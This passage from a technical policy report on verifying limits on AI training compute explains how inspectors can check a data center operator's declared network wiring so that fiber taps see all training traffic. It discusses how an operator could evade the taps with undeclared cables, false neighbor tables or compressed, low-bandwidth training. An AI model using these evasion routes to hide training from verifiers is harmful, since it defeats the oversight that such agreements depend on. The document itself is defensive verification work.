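| Either | Single-mode for both | $2.0–2.8 million | 0.5–0.7% |

With multimode fiber below the spine, moving from the looser rule to the stricter one adds about $4.8 million, all of it for transceivers. A design whose rails meet only at the core adds the same amount under the looser rule. With single-mode fiber throughout, tapping either tier costs the same, and a verifier should choose the leaf–spine links under either rule because taps there leave smaller groups and work with all three kinds of wiring.

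The stricter rule also requires changes to the slower networks. Taps on the front-end uplinks capture traffic between pods, but not between the four scalable units inside each pod. The front-end links to the servers are hard to tap because they are active optical cables. CommScope's *2026 Data Center eBook* explains that these cables have transceivers built into their ends, so a technician would have to replace about 2,048 whole cables across the cluster. The operator could more simply give each scalable unit its own front-end and management switches, with a few tapped uplinks. The management links are copper, but companies already sell active taps for one-gigabit links.

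## Checking the declared wiring and keeping it current

Every tap count so far comes from a map of the network, which in practice is the operator's topology declaration, a statement of every switch, port, cable and circuit in the cluster. A cut is complete only for the links it lists, so the verifier has to check the declaration before relying on the taps, and again whenever the wiring changes.

### One cable missing from the map

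Suppose the verifier has taps on all 8,192 spine–core links in the running example, so the largest unobserved group should be one pod of 1,024 accelerators. If an extra 400-gigabit cable connects a leaf switch in pod 1 to one in pod 2, and the declaration omits it, the two pods form an unobserved group of 2,048. All 8,192 taps still work and record accurately, but separating pod 1 from the rest now takes 1,025 taps, one more than it has. Seven such cables could join all eight pods into one unobserved group.

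A single cable carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, which is slow for the cluster. The 1.34 terabytes of gradients from the 671-billion-parameter model would take 27 seconds to cross it, too long for a ten-second training step. But if the model exchanged gradients only every 100 steps, it would use less than 3% of the cable's capacity. And 2,048 accelerators is more than the 1,400 H200-class accelerators that could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 90% utilization.

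Cankaya's feasibility study of taps lists traffic that bypasses them first among the threats to the scheme. His system overview relies on physical security, in the form of access controls, guards and inspections, to ensure that the devices are wired correctly. It treats secure setup as out of scope and lists the secure installation of taps among its open questions. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that physical monitoring forces all traffic through their device. That is fairly easy to ensure at the edge of a building, where a few fibers leave, but much harder inside a cluster with 24,576 compute cables.

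### What the declaration has to contain

The declaration should be detailed enough for the verifier to rebuild the graph and recompute every cut. Operators already keep such records. Google, for example, stores the current and planned wiring of its Jupiter network in a machine-readable format that its software uses to configure and manage the network, according to Poutievski and colleagues.

| Part of the declaration | What the operator lists | Why the verifier needs it |
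|---|---|---|
| Switches | Location of each switch, and the speed and use of every port, including empty ones | The same switch can run as 64 ports or 512 |
| Cables and patch panels | Both ends of every cable, and the path of each fiber through panels and shuffle boxes | Parallel links are easy to undercount |
| Servers | Every network port, the switch it leads to, and the scale-up domain | A rack connected to two groups of leaf switches joins them |
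| Planes and rails | The switches in each plane, and the tier where rails meet | One plane without taps can connect the whole cluster |
| Storage, front-end and management networks | The same details as for the compute network, and any links between networks | Slow networks can carry low-communication training |
| Optical circuit switches | The fiber in each port, and a dated log of settings | Circuits can change without anyone moving a cable |
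| Spare fibers and ports | Location and both ends | The operator can put them into service quickly |
| Links to other buildings | Every fiber that leaves, with its capacity and far end | Groups in two buildings can work together |
| Planned expansion | Dates and affected links | Taps have to be ready before the new links carry traffic |

Some of the declared wiring is easy to check by arithmetic. The running example has 640 compute switches with 64 ports each, or 40,960 ports. Its 8,192 server cables use one switch port each and its 16,384 cables between switches use two, for a total of 40,960. Every port therefore has a declared use, so an extra cable between two switches would have to take a port from a declared link at each end. Smaller designs have more slack. The 32 leaf switches in NVIDIA's 127-server design have 1,024 downward ports and the servers need only 1,016, so an inspector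 should ask what the other eight are for.

Inspectors should also count the network cables on each server. NVIDIA's published designs imply 13 per server: eight for compute, two for storage, two for the front-end network and one for management. Inspectors should trace any extra cable.

An operator may not want to give a rival government a complete diagram of its network. It could instead give the verifier a hash of the declaration, as it does with tapped traffic, and reveal only the pages that inspectors are about to check. The secure facility that compares data with fingerprints could compute the cuts from the full declaration.

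### Walking the cables and counting ports

The most direct check is to start at a switch, read the label on each port, follow its cable to the other end and compare both ends with the declaration. This finds extra cables, missing cables, links between networks that are supposed to be separate, and splitters on the wrong fiber.

At two minutes per cable, tracing the 24,576 compute cables would take one inspector about 820 hours, or ten inspectors about two weeks. The other three networks have at least 5,000 more cables. The best time to trace cables is during construction, when the cable trays are open and the cluster isn't yet earning money.

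Some connections are hard to follow by eye. Fibers change places inside patch panels and shuffle boxes, so a technician has to send light in at one end and see where it comes out. A cable that passes through a wall has to be checked on the other side too. For channels that use no cable, Baker and colleagues suggest combining inspections, cameras, physical barriers and sensors.

The main weakness of a walk is that it shows the wiring only as it was on the day of the visit. The remaining checks are partly for finding out whether the wiring has changed since.

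### Comparing neighbor tables

Most Ethernet switches use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Each device regularly sends its name and port number to the device at the other end of each cable, and each switch stores what it receives in a neighbor table. InfiniBand, which NVIDIA's H200 design uses for the compute network, has a central program called the subnet manager that queries every device to map the connections.

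Every cable between two switches should appear in the tables of both. The 16,384 such cables in the running example produce 32,768 entries, which software can compare with the declaration using very little computation. This comparison works well for finding honest mistakes, such as two swapped cables. Google uses LLDP for this check after each change to Jupiter.

The tables omit cables that are in place but idle, because a switched-off port has no neighbor to list. They also omit splitters, patch panels and optical circuit switches, which don't send LLDP packets of their own. The more serious problem is that the tables come from the operator's equipment, which could report false neighbors.

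Taps can partly make up for this, because LLDP packets cross the same fibers as other traffic. Devices send them every 30 seconds by default, so a recorder that stays on a link for a minute should capture one or two, provided it keeps all LLDP packets rather than a sample. The verifier can then compare the name in the packet with the link the splitter is supposed to be on.

In a network with optical circuit switches, the verifier can also use neighbor tables to check the log of switch settings. In Jupiter, LLDP works on the logical map, so a neighbor table names the block at the far end of a circuit and not the mirrors in between. The verifier can predict the neighbors by combining the list of fixed fibers with the log. If the tables disagree with that prediction, at least one of the three records is wrong.

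### Comparing traffic totals

A packet switch forwards nearly everything it receives, so it should send out about as many bytes in a minute as it takes in. If a leaf switch takes in 90 terabytes in a minute and its declared ports send out 88, the other two may have left through an undeclared cable, since a 400-gigabit link can carry three terabytes a minute.

A mismatch can have innocent causes. Switches drop packets when they are overloaded, and they sometimes copy one packet to several ports. NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can also add up gradients from several accelerators inside the network and forward only the sum, so the totals no longer match at all. An operator who uses that feature would have to turn it off during the check.

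Small flows can be hard to distinguish from ordinary mismatches between expected and measured traffic. Google predicts the load on Jupiter's links from its map of the network and the measured traffic between blocks. Poutievski and colleagues compared over a million such predictions with measurements from six networks over a month, and the typical error was under 2% of a link's capacity. On a 400-gigabit link, 2% is one gigabyte per second. That is slightly less than the 671-billion-parameter model would send if it exchanged updates every 100 steps, and about 75 times what it would send if those updates were also compressed a hundredfold. Byte counters on a single switch are more exact than a prediction, but ordinary mismatches would have to be very small for compressed traffic to stand out.

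Each switch keeps byte counters for its ports, but the operator's own software runs them, so the verifier also has to consider whether to rely on them. To get independent totals for one core switch, the verifier would have to record both directions of all 64 links at once, which takes 128 receivers. The verifier could save equipment by recording only the upward fibers, leaving one pod untapped, or using a selector that passes one link in 256, but then it couldn't get these totals.

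A cheaper approach is to collect the operator's counters and check them at random. When a recorder is on a link, the verifier compares the load it measures with the operator's reported figure for the same minute. This works only on links that have taps. Taps between leaf and spine allow independent readings for half of a leaf switch's ports, while taps between spine and core allow none.

Even perfect totals would miss a cable that carried no traffic during the check, or one that connected two servers' network cards directly instead of through a switch.

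### Sending test traffic

The verifier can also ask the operator to send known data between two machines and see which taps record it. A packet from pod 1 to pod 2 should appear at one of pod 1's 1,024 upward taps. If it appears at a tap labeled as pod 3's, or doesn't appear at all, then a splitter, a label or a cable is wrong.

Each packet tests only one path, so the test needs many packets. If the switches choose uplinks at random, a pod must make about 7,700 separate connections, on average, before each of its core links has carried at least one. With a protocol such as MRC, which lets the operator specify paths, the test can cover the links one at a time. The recorders limit how fast the test can run. A selector that spends a minute on each of its 256 links needs a little over four hours, and all 32 selectors can work at the same time, so the verifier could test every tap in the cluster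 in an afternoon.

Sending test packets is the best check that the taps work. It finds dead splitters, swapped fibers and links that lead to the wrong pod. It is a poor way to find an undeclared cable, because the operator's routing determines where the packets go, and a cable the routing doesn't use won't carry any.

The verifier could reverse the test by asking the operator to shut down every declared link out of a pod, including its links to the slower networks, and then trying to reach the pod from outside. Any reply would have come by a route missing from the map. This would expose a forgotten maintenance link or an overlooked connection between two storage switches, but not a cable that the operator had deliberately disabled for the day. The pod's 1,024 accelerators would sit idle throughout, so the parties would probably save this test for planned maintenance.

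### Unannounced inspection

An operator who knows the inspection date can have the wiring in order by then. Unannounced visits remove that advantage and require no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also describes an auditing framework whose top level includes short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and destructive testing. The framework's designers call its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

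Inspectors on a short visit can check only a sample of the cables, and a random sample is likely to miss a single misreported one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. But 0.1% of the running example's compute cables is about 25, and a single cable can join two pods. A random sample of 3,200 cables has only a 13% chance of including any particular one.

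Sampling switches works better because inspectors can find an undeclared cable between two switches at either end. If they checked every port on 128 of the 512 leaf and spine switches, they would have a 44% chance of finding a particular cable. Over six visits, each with a new random selection, the chance would rise to 97% if the cable stayed in place. Each visit would take about 68 hours of work, at 30 seconds for each of 8,192 ports.

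Visits are also more useful with a record of what happened between them. Cankaya's overview calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the data center, which devices they handle, and the cabling of the taps. An inspector could compare this record with the operator's repair log and first check any switch that someone opened without a logged reason. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at each site and set up security cameras, and inspectors could also count ports on the same visit.

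### Repairs, rerouting and expansion

A large network keeps changing as links fail, technicians replace parts and operators add machines, so the declaration has to be a running log instead of a single document.

When Google adds blocks or redistributes links in its Jupiter network, software works out a new map that changes as few connections as possible, then divides the work into stages so that enough capacity stays in service. At each stage it moves traffic off the affected links, reprograms the optical circuit switches, and sends LLDP packets over the new links to look for cabling errors. It then tests whether each link reaches the right neighbor, with enough light and few enough errors. Urata and colleagues describe these tests as a cable audit, which checks that packets get across, followed by a bit-error-rate test.

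At least 90% of the links in a stage have to pass before the next stage begins, and technicians repair the rest on the spot or at the end. A stage of 1,000 links can therefore leave up to 100 awaiting repair. Links usually fail because of wrong cabling, loose plugs, dust or worn parts. Until they are repaired, the actual wiring legitimately differs from the plan, so the verifier would need the list of failed links as well as the plan.

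These audits would give a verifier a good record of every link that changed. But they are designed to check that intended links work, not to find unplanned ones, so they can't replace an inspection of the ports.

Some changes happen too fast for advance notice. Jupiter reroutes traffic within seconds or minutes of a failure, whereas a change to its block-level links takes hours. Rerouting doesn't matter to a verifier with a complete cut, because every alternative route also crosses the cut. Optical circuit switches keep their settings if they lose contact with the control software, but not if the power fails. After a power failure, the software has to set up the circuits again, and the log should include the new settings.

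Repairs are the most likely accidental cause of a tap failure. A technician who replaces a cable in a hurry may leave out the splitter, and the tap then receives no light. If the recorder picks one tap at random each minute, it has a 95% chance of picking the failed one within about 13 hours. Leaving out the splitter also makes the light at the far end of the link stronger, by roughly 0.8 decibels for a 90/10 splitter, which the operator's own equipment can measure.

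Taps stay useful longest when they are close to the group they isolate. A splitter at the spine end of a spine–core link stays useful if the operator replaces the core switches with new ones or with optical circuit switches (OCSes), but a splitter beside the core switch has to move with it. In Jupiter, repairs usually leave each fiber at the same position on the OCS front panel, so a tap on the fiber can stay where it is.

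| Change | Is the cut still complete? | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Switches route around a failed link | Yes | Note the fault, which may explain an idle tap |
| Technicians replace a cable or transceiver | Yes, if the splitter is still in the path | Send test traffic over the link |
| An OCS changes its circuits | Yes, if the taps are on the fixed fibers | Update the log of settings |
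| The operator puts spare uplinks into service | Only if they already have taps | Count again |
| The operator adds a pod or a link to another building | Not until the new links have taps | Count again, including the slower networks |
| Servers or racks move to other leaf switches | Perhaps not | Work out the unobserved groups again |
| Two networks start sharing switches | Perhaps not | Count again for both networks |
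| Faster accelerators replace older ones | Yes, but the permitted group is smaller | Recalculate the group size |

The last row is easy to overlook because no cable has to move, but taps placed correctly for the old chips may be a tier too high for the new ones.

An agreement could require notice before any planned change that triggers a new count, and require the new taps to be in place before the links carry traffic. Emergency repairs would need a looser rule, perhaps a log entry the same day and a test of the affected taps soon after. Google schedules manual work so that technicians move between neighboring OCS racks, which would make the work easier for an inspector to watch.

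### How nuclear inspectors check a design

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under its standard safeguards agreements, a state describes each facility's layout, where nuclear material will be and how it will move, and the procedures for keeping account of it. The state must also report relevant modifications in advance. Inspectors may visit throughout the facility's life to compare the declared design with the building. Baker and colleagues explain that some visits take place during construction, to make sure a plant has no hidden rooms or pipes.

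Nuclear safeguards have shown that the timing of a declaration matters. States originally had to declare a new facility's design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board asked for this information as soon as a state decides to build. Iran announced in 2007 that it was returning to the older rule, a change the agency did not accept, and in 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant already under construction at Fordow. A data center operator would similarly declare its network before ordering the cables. The verifier could then inspect the cable trays while they are open, and the operator could buy single-mode optics from the start.

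Baker and colleagues suggest using design checks to look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared clusters. They treat these checks as a supplement, too limited to achieve any of their main verification goals alone. The checks have a larger role in tap placement because the taps' evidence depends on them, and an undeclared cable is in some ways like a hidden pipe.

The comparison fails in several places. Uranium leaves traces on surfaces that inspectors can find long afterward, and the IAEA regularly takes environmental samples, but data leaves no trace on the fiber it crossed. Nuclear material also can't be in two places at once, so an inspector can add up what came in, what went out and what remains. A copy of a model can leave a building while the original stays, so comparing totals works for the packets passing through a switch but can't show whether a model has left.

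Design changes are also much slower in a nuclear plant. Moving a pipe usually means shutting down part of the plant and sending in workers, while an operator with optical circuit switches can redirect thousands of links in a few hours without anyone entering the room. Periodic visits suit the plant, but the cluster also needs a continuous log and taps in positions that don't depend on how the switches are set.

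The IAEA's experience also suggests that the verifier shouldn't rely only on its own inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They recommend whistleblower programs for AI agreements, and say the people who build and maintain data centers are potential whistleblowers. An undeclared cable usually needs a technician to install it, and probably others to keep it out of the records and work around it during repairs.
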